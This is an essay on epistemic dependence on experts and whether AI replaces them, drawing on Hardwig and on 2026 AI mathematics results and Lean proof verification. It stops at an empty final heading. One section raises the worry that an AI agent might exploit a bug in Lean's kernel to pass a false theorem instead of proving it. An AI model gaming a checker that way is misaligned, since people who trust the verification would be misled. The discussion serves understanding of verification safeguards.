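# Does AI Make Experts Unnecessary? Epistemic Dependence in Mathematics and Beyond

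## What does it mean to depend on experts for what we know?

Epistemic dependence means relying on someone else's good reasons for a belief when you cannot assess those reasons yourself ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, but very few have read the studies, and most could not judge them if they did. They got the belief from experts, usually through teachers, doctors and newspapers. Experts are people who know much more about a field than most and have the skill to answer new questions in it. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for being told something, considered as a source of knowledge.

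For a long time, most philosophers of knowledge said little about testimony and concentrated on what a single person can find out by looking and reasoning. The modern discussion of experts starts largely from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which argued that a person can rationally believe many things without having the evidence for them, and that people who tried to do without experts would end up with worse beliefs. The question has returned because many people now give this kind of authority to generative AI tools, for tasks from programming to summarising patient consultations, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes.

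### A mechanic's diagnosis

Hardwig says he believes, without evidence, that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. Suppose a mechanic told him so. He could check the answer by examining the claim and its support, but he would have to take the carburettor apart and know what a worn one looks like. (Paying for the repair and seeing whether the stalling stops would be a partial check, though an expensive one.) Or he could assess the source, judging whether the mechanic is likely to be right without examining her reasons. He could ask whether she has repaired many cars like his, whether she earns more if she finds a fault, and whether a second garage agrees. The second garage's opinion helps only if it is independent of the first. Cardiff University's *Depending on others for knowledge* gives the example of a traveller lost in a city who, after asking one passer-by,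 would not ask that person's companion for a second opinion.

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed. The car's owner relies on both the mechanic and the jack that holds the car up. If the jack slips, he has had bad luck or bought a bad jack, but if the mechanic invented the fault to sell a repair, she has wronged him. Trust is reliance on someone we can hold responsible for letting us down. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished the two by how people react, since they are disappointed when reliance fails but can feel betrayed when trust does. Philosophers still disagree about what turns reliance into trust, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists theories that relate trust in different ways to optimism, belief, obligation and monitoring.

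If the mechanic is right and the owner believes her, he plausibly knows that the carburettor is at fault, but she also understands why. Understanding is grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. She can explain how the worn part upsets the flow of fuel, and she will recognise the same trouble in the next car. She can tell him her conclusion in a sentence, but she can't pass on her grasp of engines that way. People often don't mind lacking this understanding of carburettors, but they mind more when it concerns their own bodies. Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* points out that a patient who learns something by taking a doctor's word may still want to see how things fit together when the stakes are high.

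### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig confines himself to claims for which evidence exists, and he counts as evidence anything that helps to establish that a claim is true, sound arguments as well as facts. Take such a claim, p. An expert, B, has evidence for p. A layperson, A, has none, but has good reasons to think that B has carried out the inquiry that p calls for. Their relation then has this form:

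> A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe that p.

Hardwig holds that a layperson who has good reason to think an expert has evidence for a claim also has a good reason to believe the claim, though one of an odd sort, because it is not itself evidence for the claim. He argues first that the case for the claim is no stronger after the layperson learns of the expert's evidence than it was before. Second, a chain of people who each cite the next establishes nothing unless the last person has examined the evidence.

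Anyone who thinks of evidence in terms of probability will object to the first ground, because a reliable expert's word makes p more likely from A's standpoint. Hardwig anticipated a similar objection. He answers that if another expert has evidence against p, only B's own evidence carries weight against it, not A's reasons for believing B. He also allows that the dispute depends on how one defines "evidence". The weaker claim that A's reasons depend logically on B's is much harder to deny, and Hardwig says that most of his argument needs only that.

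Hardwig then considers the worst case for a layperson who relies on an expert. The layperson has not done the inquiry and may lack the competence to do it, perhaps permanently. Hardwig himself confesses to a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" and doubts that he could ever acquire the evidence for relativity, however long he studied. The layperson may also be unable to judge the expert's evidence, or even understand it. Hardwig thinks the layperson's belief can still be rational. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If rational belief required having the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which Hardwig considers absurd.

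### Thinking for oneself

This conclusion conflicts with an old ideal. Kant made "think for oneself" one of his three maxims for avoiding error. Descartes set out to doubt whatever he could not establish by his own reasoning, and the Royal Society took as its motto *nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". On this view, a responsible person who cannot yet judge an expert's claim should study the subject until they can.

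Hardwig argues that a person with the talent could learn enough to stop relying on any one expert, but not on all of them, because there is too much to learn. Someone who insisted on independence everywhere would hold beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested", and so less rational than those he could have had by deferring, that is, by adopting a source's view because it is that source's view. Checking up on the expert doesn't restore independence either. Someone who wants to know how mass media affect voters can ask a political science department who has done the best work on the subject, but he is then relying on more experts. This only adds a link to the chain: A has good reasons to believe that C has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe that p.

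He draws a hard consequence from this. A layperson may raise an objection, even a devastating one, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. The layperson may therefore have to accept that an objection is a poor one while it still seems to him a good one. Hardwig allows one large exception. Laypeople can refuse to defer on grounds that concern the expert and leave the subject matter aside: she has a stake in the outcome, she is lying, she is covering for her colleagues. He remarks that such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits. Where the best experts disagree, he thinks that the layperson must suspend judgement or admit to choosing on no rational basis. (Alvin Goldman later proposed tests for choosing between experts.)

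Depending on experts still leaves room for curiosity. Hardwig does not call it irrational for a patient to read about her illness, ask better questions or catch a mistake in her notes. He objects to her making the diagnosis herself, even if she has done the reading. Later philosophers have criticized the ideal of intellectual autonomy itself. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that the term is at best a misleading name for the virtue of being good at weighing what other people say against one's own thinking.

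### Experts who depend on experts

Even experts seldom hold all the evidence themselves. Hardwig's main example is a *Physical Review Letters* article with 99 authors, which reports measurements of charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle, from an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. One of the 99, the physicist William Bugg, described the work to Hardwig. Building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. For the analysis, the team split into five regional groups, which examined more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 events and found 47 that showed charm.

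Hardwig says that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the apparatus. Even a genius with several lifetimes could not have replaced them, because Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years.

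Hardwig admits that particle physics is an extreme case. But scientists in every field cite results they have not reproduced, and he reads most such footnotes as appeals to authority. He thinks fraud horrifies researchers because it makes them face how much of their own work rests on other people's. On his account, an expert is an expert partly because she so often defers to others as a layperson would, even within her own field. Hardwig went further in a later article, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), writing that in most disciplines "those who do not trust cannot know", since researchers can get much of the evidence only by trusting one another. He did not think fear of punishment could replace trust. According to Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, he argued that institutions often fail to punish fraud or punish it ineffectively.

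Mathematicians often rely on other experts' word, even though mathematics looks like the best candidate for an exception. A proof is supposed to give a competent reader everything needed to check it, but Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, report that while some mathematicians rework every result they use, many use published theorems without checking the proofs. They quote Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem by Frederick Almgren whose proof ran to 1,728 pages in preprint. Hales wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to let him cite it, and said he would count himself very fortunate to get through the proof in a year. Readers also can't assume that a referee has checked a published proof. Some referees check line by line, but others hold that correctness is the author's responsibility, and a reader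 cannot tell which kind of review a given paper received.

To guard against errors, many mathematicians want to hear from several experts who have checked a proof before they build on it without checking it themselves. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, in *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), argue that they are right to, because experts with different backgrounds check in different ways and so catch different errors. Such checking mattered for the Bieberbach conjecture, which says that $|a_n| \leq n$ for every coefficient of a one-to-one analytic function on the unit disc written as $z + a_2z^2 + a_3z^3 + \dots$. Louis de Branges proved it in 1984, but his colleagues did not believe him at first because he had announced other advances that turned out to be wrong, as ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) recounts. It was sensible to doubt him on that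 record, but a team at the Steklov Institute in Leningrad went through the argument itself and confirmed it. A mathematician who uses the theorem today without reading the proof depends on people like them.

The division of cognitive labour spreads inquiry over many people, each of whom knows a small part of what the group knows. It lets a group find out things that no member could alone. Philip Kitcher modelled how a community should spread its members over rival approaches. The division of labour can also make dependence sensible even for people who are able to check. In *Trust in Science*, Kristina Rolin counts A as dependent on B when B has the evidence and A does better to rely on B than to spend the time needed to acquire and fully understand it. Hilary Putnam described a related "division of linguistic labour" in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Most people can use the word "gold"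 without being able to tell gold from a good imitation, because some speakers know the tests and the others rely on them. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms. So people depend on experts for the meanings of their words as well as for the truth of what they say.

### Who knows the result?

Knowledge requires more than rational belief. On the standard analysis, someone knows that p if she believes it, has good reasons for it, and it is true. Hardwig asks whether those reasons can be somebody else's. Suppose a physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He has no idea what a quark is, but he looks up the physicist's credentials and finds them unsurpassed. Does he now know that a quark is a fundamental particle?

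Hardwig describes how a research result comes about (the names here replace the letters he uses for people). Ann knows that m, and Bob knows that n. Carol knows that Ann knows m, and knows for herself that if m, then o. Dan knows that Bob knows n and that Carol knows o, and he knows for himself that n and o together give p. Eve knows that Dan knows p. Nobody who believes p has all the evidence for it, and there is no other way to find it out. Hardwig asks whether anyone knows p.

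Hardwig sees two acceptable answers. Either Dan and Eve know p vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or the five know it together, as a community, and each should say "we know" and never "I know". He notes in passing that a "courageous enough epistemologist" could say that nobody knows p, but then much of modern science is not knowledge. In 1985 he suspected that the communal answer would be easier to accept, since it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand the claim and have the evidence, although the knower is then no longer a person. Miller and Freiman connect the vicarious answer with his 1991 article.

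Mathematicians distinguish knowing that a theorem is correct from knowing its proof, which makes the vicarious answer somewhat less strange. As Habgood-Coote and Tanswell explain in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, one can get the first kind of knowledge from testimony, but the second requires understanding the proof's key steps and being able to carry out most of them. Dan and Eve could have the first without the second. For very large collaborative proofs, though, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think that any good account has to include the group of mathematicians. Their example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of an important part of algebra. The classification took many mathematicians decades.

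Which answer is right makes little difference to someone deciding whether to take a medicine, because both require somebody to have the evidence at each link. If Ann only guessed that m, then neither the five together nor Eve alone knows p, however carefully Eve chose whom to believe.

### Does a hearer need reasons to believe a speaker?

Philosophers' main objection to Hardwig is that he leaves the hearer with too little. The disagreement goes back to the eighteenth century. David Hume held that we may believe what people tell us only as far as experience has shown such people to be reliable. Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to believe others by default, much as we believe our eyes and our memory, until we have reason to doubt them. Hume's successors are called reductionists because they reduce the authority of testimony to that of observation and inference. Reid's successors, including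 C. A. J. Coady, are called anti-reductionists.

Reductionists reply to Hardwig that hearers usually have more evidence than he admits. They may lack direct evidence for p, but they have indirect evidence: several people report the same thing, the speaker seems sincere and competent, the experts' predictions have mostly come true. Miller and Freiman attribute this reply to Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Goldman. If such indirect evidence is enough for knowledge, an individual can know p for reasons of her own, and we don't have to choose between vicarious knowers and knowing communities.

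In 2015, Boaz Miller compared two cases in which a scientist accepts a colleague's claim of a discovery. In the first, the colleague has sufficient evidence for the claim. In the second, the colleague's evidence is defective, which Miller says is common enough when discoveries are announced. The scientist has exactly the same grounds for believing the colleague in both cases, but gains knowledge only in the first. Miller concludes that the colleague's evidence must make the difference, so part of what justifies the scientist's belief lies outside the scientist's own mind.

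A reductionist need not accept that last step. She can say that the hearer was equally justified both times but was unlucky once, like someone who reads the time off a stopped clock. But even on her account, whether the hearer knows depends on whether someone else did the necessary work, and the hearer cannot see whether they did.

The two sides are also closer than their labels suggest. Hardwig requires A to have good reasons for believing that B has good reasons, which a reductionist could accept. That leaves open where A's reasons come from. A few come from A's own experience, such as seeing that an earlier repair held or that a forecast was right, but most come from other people. A patient who sees a cardiologist on her doctor's recommendation has a positive reason to believe what the cardiologist tells her, but that reason is itself testimony.

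## What is the argument that AI makes experts unnecessary?

On Hardwig's account, people depend on experts because nobody has the time or talent to gather the evidence for everything they need to believe. A cheap source of expert answers would change that, and in 2026 AI systems began to look like one, first in mathematics. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas wrote on his blog that he never again expected to prove a theorem because he was "actually needed to prove it", as Quanta Magazine reported in *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Anyone who extends this thought from people who prove theorems to experts of every kind arrives at the replacement argument, which has five premises:

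1. Society relies on experts because it needs answers that it cannot produce itself.
2. AI can supply those answers.
3. People can tell without experts which answers to believe.
4. A correct answer is all they need.
5. The supply of good answers does not itself depend on experts.

Therefore, society no longer needs to depend on human experts.

### What would refute each premise

The "because" in premise 1 has to mean "only because". If people also go to experts for other things, they will have a reason to keep going however good AI's answers become. The owner of a building wants an engineer's calculation and also the engineer's signature, which helps settle who pays if the roof collapses. A judge's ruling ends a dispute even when both lawyers predicted it correctly. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show that such services are a large part of what society wants from experts.

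Premise 2, which is about ability, is false if AI systems continue to do worse than experts on some kinds of questions that people bring to experts. A single failure is only weak evidence against it, because the next model may succeed.

Like Hardwig's car owner with the mechanic, someone who gets an answer from an AI system can check the answer or assess its source. Premise 3 holds only if they can do at least one of these without an expert's help. Suppose a system gives the right diagnosis 98 times in 100. That record is an excellent reason to believe it, but the user has to learn the figure from somebody, and doctors probably judged which diagnoses were right. The premise fails wherever laypeople can only tell good answers from bad ones by going back to experts.

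Premises 1 and 4 are easy to confuse, but someone can reject either and keep the other. A patient might want only the right answer from her doctor and still be worse off for not understanding it. Suppose an AI system correctly tells her to take one drug, and a month later she starts taking another. She could ask again, but only if it occurs to her that the second drug might change the answer. Cases where people have correct answers but do badly because they don't understand them count against premise 4.

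Premise 5 is about where the answers come from. AI systems learned much of what they can do from experts' writings, but this alone doesn't refute the premise, since people could rely entirely on the work of past experts without needing future ones. A critic has to show that the answers would get worse or become outdated if experts stopped running experiments, correcting mistakes and training successors.

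The argument needs all five premises, and they may hold in one field and fail in another. If premise 2 is false, the argument's defenders can wait for a better model, but better answers won't help them if premise 1 is false.

### Three conclusions that people run together

"We won't need experts" can mean that we will no longer depend on other people for knowledge. *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 with a counterexample short enough to tweet. Roughly, the conjecture was that a map built from polynomials can always be undone by another such map if a certain determinant is a non-zero constant. Someone who knows enough algebra can work out the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it can't be undone. She then doesn't rely on anyone's word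 for the result, including Anthropic's.

Most people who ask an AI system a question don't do this. They believe the answer because the system has been right before, or because others speak well of it. They then depend on AI systems and their makers instead of on experts. Hardwig's formula needs adjusting, since it is debatable whether a machine has reasons, but the user still relies on work that she cannot assess. She might no longer need human experts, as the replacement argument claims, but she would be no more independent than before.

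Dependence on experts may also remain and become more fragile. Ken Ono, a mathematician who left academia for the AI company Axiom Math, told an audience at Berkeley in September that students might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist", according to Quanta Magazine. If warnings like his put off students who would have learned to catch an AI system's mistakes, and somebody still has to catch them, society would need experts as much as it does now but have fewer of them.

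Premise 3 largely determines which of these happens. If people can check the answers, their dependence ends for those answers. If they can only assess the source, it shifts to the source. If they can do neither but dismiss the experts anyway, their dependence becomes more fragile.

### Why the argument arose in mathematics

Mathematics suits the argument unusually well. A mathematician can write a formal proof in a computer language such as Lean, with every step following from stated axioms by fixed rules. A program called a proof assistant then checks the proof mechanically, which appealed to mathematicians who had to take a colleague's word for a proof of 1,728 pages. Solving a problem in pure mathematics also takes no laboratory, patients or fieldwork, so an AI system can do all the work on a computer. And mathematicians had published lists of famous unsolved problems, which gave AI companies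 a public test they couldn't be accused of designing to suit themselves.

In June, mathematicians warned of a threat to the autonomy of their field in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. On 8 September, it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven in 2000.

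The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could speed up without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth its motion. A proof now shows that it can, by describing a fluid that begins at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another of its models needed 17 more hours to write and verify the formal proof in Lean. OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the prize.

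This is strong evidence for premise 2 in mathematics, but it supports premise 5 less well. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, moved agents onto it when a related result made it look promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. The work also built on earlier research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had worked out how to build a singularity (the point at which the speed becomes infinite) by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but the force they needed was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calling the two men the heroes of the story. A defender of the argument can answer that this human work had already been done. Whether AI systems will need more work like it from human mathematicians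 is a separate question that one proof can't settle.

A dispute over credit began the same day. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster asked whether their private work had contributed to OpenAI's effort. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of it, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that the dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians could check OpenAI's proof in Lean but had no comparable way to check its account of the proof's origin.

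Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September. One of them, Tao (2026), posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They granted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but objected that companies were using those problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also objected to rushed announcements that left no time to cite earlier work, and wrote that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. So they accepted premise 2 for mathematics, rejected premise 4 and cast doubt on premise 5. They called the situation "a general threat to intellectual work". By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatories, according to M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher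 in Munich, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

More results followed on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups after giving its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Many of the problems apparently led to nothing that the company chose to publish. But the successes took little computing power, on average about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, and OpenAI said it would add more Lean versions as it obtained them.

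### The case for replacement

Fernando Borretti, a programmer, made his case in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), written in August, before the Navier–Stokes result. He considers the jobs that mathematicians might hope to keep. They might choose the problems, but he expects AI to develop better taste in problems than people have. They might teach what AI discovers, but he thinks AI will teach better, and few people will want lessons in frontier mathematics anyway. They might organise the results into a coherent body of theory, but he thinks AI will do that better too. Or they might study AI's mathematics, but only until the frontier is so far from the elementary parts that nobody can reach it in a lifetime.

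Borretti rejects the objection that somebody has to understand the results. He argues that AI systems will use the new mathematics to do science, and the new science to do engineering, and that "no human needs to understand any of it". He expects companies that keep people involved to understand things to lose to companies that don't. He also says mathematics differs from chess, which people still play although computers play it far better. Nobody outside chess has a use for a better chess move, he says, but science depends on mathematics, so there is money in replacing the mathematician. He thinks his points apply to other fields and tells readers to replace "mathematics" with "botany" as needed.

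Borretti foresees a world full of devices that nobody understands, in which humans are at best like pets, though he says that people can still choose otherwise. He doesn't want this outcome, which makes his testimony more persuasive in one respect. But his point about competition depends on people discovering mistakes. A company whose bridges fall down will lose customers, while one whose product does harm after twenty years, or harms people who never bought it, may beat a more careful rival even if its answers are worse. Competition could therefore remove experts where premise 3 is false.

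The economist Tyler Cowen expects the same change in his own field. Economists learn to think in terms of margins, asking what one more unit of something would cost or bring. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), Cowen suggests that fewer of them may think this way themselves once anyone can get the right answer at the press of a button. He finds this disturbing, partly because his own status depends on that kind of thought. But he recalls Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen, in which people notice present losses and overlook future gains. He expects the gains to economics to be enormous.

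He supports the replacement argument less than he first appears to. He expects mathematicians to become subordinates of AI, but he also expects funding for mathematics to rise, at least for a while. He argues that if understanding is as important as the medallists say, mathematicians can hire and promote people who work out what an AI's proof means. Experts would then have less status and different work, but they would still be needed.

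Joshua Gans, also an economist, responds to the protest in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). He points out that mathematicians set up the prize problems as a benchmark, never excluded computers, and did not complain until a machine succeeded. He argues that if the benefit lay in the search, they should already have had most of it after decades of searching. When the reclusive Grigori Perelman solved another of the prize problems in 2002, they awarded him a Fields Medal and wrote no letter of regret. Gans says they are unhappy because a new technology is reorganising their field and they no longer fully control how, not because they are sore losers.

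The comparison with Perelman is fair for the Navier–Stokes proof but less fair for the declaration as a whole, because Perelman solved one problem and the medallists were objecting to "mass production". They saw much more of it in October. Even if Gans is right about their motives, incumbents can have a stake in a true claim. His stronger point is that it is odd to offer prize money for a solution if the work of looking for it was what mattered.

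### From mathematics to everything else

Some people reason that if AI can master the most demanding field, it will master the rest. Saunders reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT has said mathematicians may be "the canary in the coal mine" for many other professions. The comparison only partly supports this argument, because a canary succumbs before the miners by being more sensitive to gas. Mathematics may likewise have been affected first because it is more susceptible to AI. Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, counts it among the most codifiable fields, roughly those whose tasks people can spell out in explicit rules.

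The inference assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. The best argument against this, which Borretti himself raises, is that AI may progress more slowly in fields where answers are harder to check. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewards are easy to assign when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but much harder for a diagnosis or a historical judgement. Borretti replies that thousands of very clever people are now working on the problem, with billions of dollars behind them. That is a reason to expect some progress, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI's description of the Navier–Stokes model as strong across its benchmarks, not only in mathematics, also supports his side.

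Even if AI comes to answer the hardest questions in every field, that would establish only premise 2. It would not show whether a patient can recognise a wrong diagnosis, or whether a right one is all she needs.

The other way of extending the argument holds that society only ever wanted experts, in any field, for their answers. On this view, mathematics is just an early field where society can get the answers without the experts, and the argument doesn't depend on mathematics being hard. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, recalls a great-uncle who could multiply large numbers in his head. Employers once valued such people highly, and now they are a curiosity. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of navigation. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and today anyone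 can read off a position with "no expertise".

This version assumes that premises 1 and 4 hold everywhere, and that people can separate answers from the experts who give them, as they can with a product or a position on a map. Nguyen's example is also awkward because, although the sailor with a GPS receiver needs no expertise, engineers have to keep the satellites and their clocks working. Sailors stopped depending on navigators and began to depend on engineers.

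There is some evidence that institutions rewarded answers. Doğan, who agrees that mathematics is about understanding, points out that departments count papers and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Not all mathematicians put understanding first, either. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum, where people at one end mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He worried that the declaration might imply that many mathematicians, including him, had the wrong temperament.

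But past payments are poor evidence of what people wanted. According to Saunders, Terence Tao told a workshop on 4 September that until very recently, people could answer a difficult question only by understanding it. Anyone who paid for an answer therefore also got an expert who understood it, and never had to say which of the two they were paying for. AI now makes it possible to buy the answer alone. Saunders proposes waiting to see whether anyone will still pay for a person who can say what a result means and what to do next.

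## Whom must we still trust when a computer has checked a proof?

The premise that people can tell which answers to believe without experts is easiest to defend in mathematics. Someone who knows enough algebra can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture herself, but most results take far longer to check. A proof assistant lets people check arguments that nobody could check by hand, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 as 17 million lines of code.

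### How Lean checks a proof

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of statements in which each statement B either is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article that strictly followed this definition. Mathematicians leave out whatever they expect a competent reader to fill in, so checking their work takes a competent reader.

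Mathematicians who write a proof in Lean have to supply the steps that a proof on paper can leave out. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. He uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics.

Every Lean proof starts from axioms. Lean has three standard ones, in addition to the rules built into its logic. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another treats objects as equal once someone has decided to count them as the same, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, picks a member from any collection that isn't empty. People build definitions from these axioms and rules, so that "prime number" is ultimately defined in terms of zero and adding one. They then write a statement using the defined terms, followed by its proof.

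People usually write a proof as a series of short commands called tactics, and Lean works out the detailed steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step correctly uses an axiom, a definition, an earlier theorem or a rule of logic. If a buggy tactic produces a bad step, the kernel should reject it. Lean accepts the theorem only if the kernel accepts the whole proof.

The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. If Louis de Branges had been able to send his colleagues a Lean proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, his earlier mistakes would not have mattered. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Simons Foundation (*From Trust to Verification*, 2026) that what mathematicians probably love most about Lean is being able to work with people they have never met.

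It also means people can let an AI system write the Lean, even one that makes mistakes. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a team that had spent almost two years formalizing a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company's AI system finished the job. Taylor now offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

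### When a checked theorem means too little

The kernel tests whether a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot test whether the statement is what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts false statements as well as true ones, but it will not accept a proof of a false one, so anyone who tries to prove this version will probably discover the mistake.

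It is harder to notice a mistake that makes a theorem too easy. Suppose someone repairs Buzzard's version by requiring $a$ and $b$ to be positive. She also adds an assumption about size. In any solution $c$ would have to be larger than $b$, so she could assume $b \leq c$ and lose nothing, but she types it the wrong way round:

```
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
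    (hbc : c ≤ b) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
  have h1 : c^n ≤ b^n := Nat.pow_le_pow_left hbc n
  have h2 : 0 < a^n := pow_pos ha n
  omega
```

Everything from `theorem` to `:= by` is the statement. In English, if $n$ is at least 3, $a$ and $b$ are positive and $c$ is no larger than $b$, then $a^n + b^n$ is not equal to $c^n$. The last three lines are the proof. Since $c$ is no larger than $b$, $c^n$ is no larger than $b^n$. Since $a$ is positive, so is $a^n$. The tactic `omega`, which handles inequalities between whole numbers, combines these facts to show that $a^n + b^n$ is larger than $b^n$ and therefore larger than $c^n$.

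Each step is correct, so the kernel accepts the proof. But the assumption `hbc` excludes every case in which there could have been a solution, and what remains is only a school exercise, though it has the name of a famous theorem. An attentive reader might notice that the proof never uses the assumption that $n$ is at least 3, although the equation has plenty of solutions when $n$ is 2. Lean would warn her about the unused assumption, but it doesn't treat that as an error.

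Definitions can mislead readers too. Mathlib gives every division a value, and sets $x/0$ equal to 0, which saves people from having to prove again and again that they are not dividing by zero. As a result, Lean also accepts this:

```
theorem reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

A proof in Lean can appear to show that some real number has a reciprocal of zero, which is false under the textbook definition of division. No contradiction follows, because Lean's division sign stands for a slightly different operation. But a reader who didn't know this convention would come away from a correct proof with a false belief.

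Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code among the results that OpenAI released in October, and says that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, and its Lean code proves only a corollary. Buzzard had no reason to think that the other files would fail his tests, but nobody had yet run the tests on many of them.

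The kernel also accepts axioms without proof. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then prove it in one line, but this is easy to detect because a Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. It is harder to be sure that the standard axioms never lead to a contradiction, but mathematicians who write on paper make much the same assumptions, so Lean adds little risk here.

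### Bugs in the checker

Lean's developers advertise on its website that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". In August 2026, de Moura published two post-mortems on kernel bugs of the kind that could make Lean accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) recounts that few such bugs were known until AI models became very good at finding them. Some people also worried that an AI agent might look for a bug to exploit instead of a proof. Breitner, who helps develop Lean, has never seen an agent try this without being asked.

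Lean's developers had long advised people to run important proofs through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one would probably not be in the others. After August, Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that the official kernel checked this proof. This is a little circular, but con-leche would approve a false theorem as a result only if the official kernel had passed a faulty proof about con-leche and con-leche also had a flaw that affected that theorem.

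There could still be a bug in the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both languages' compilers have the same bug. Faulty hardware is less of a worry, because people run the checks on different computers.

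### Who checked the Riemann hypothesis

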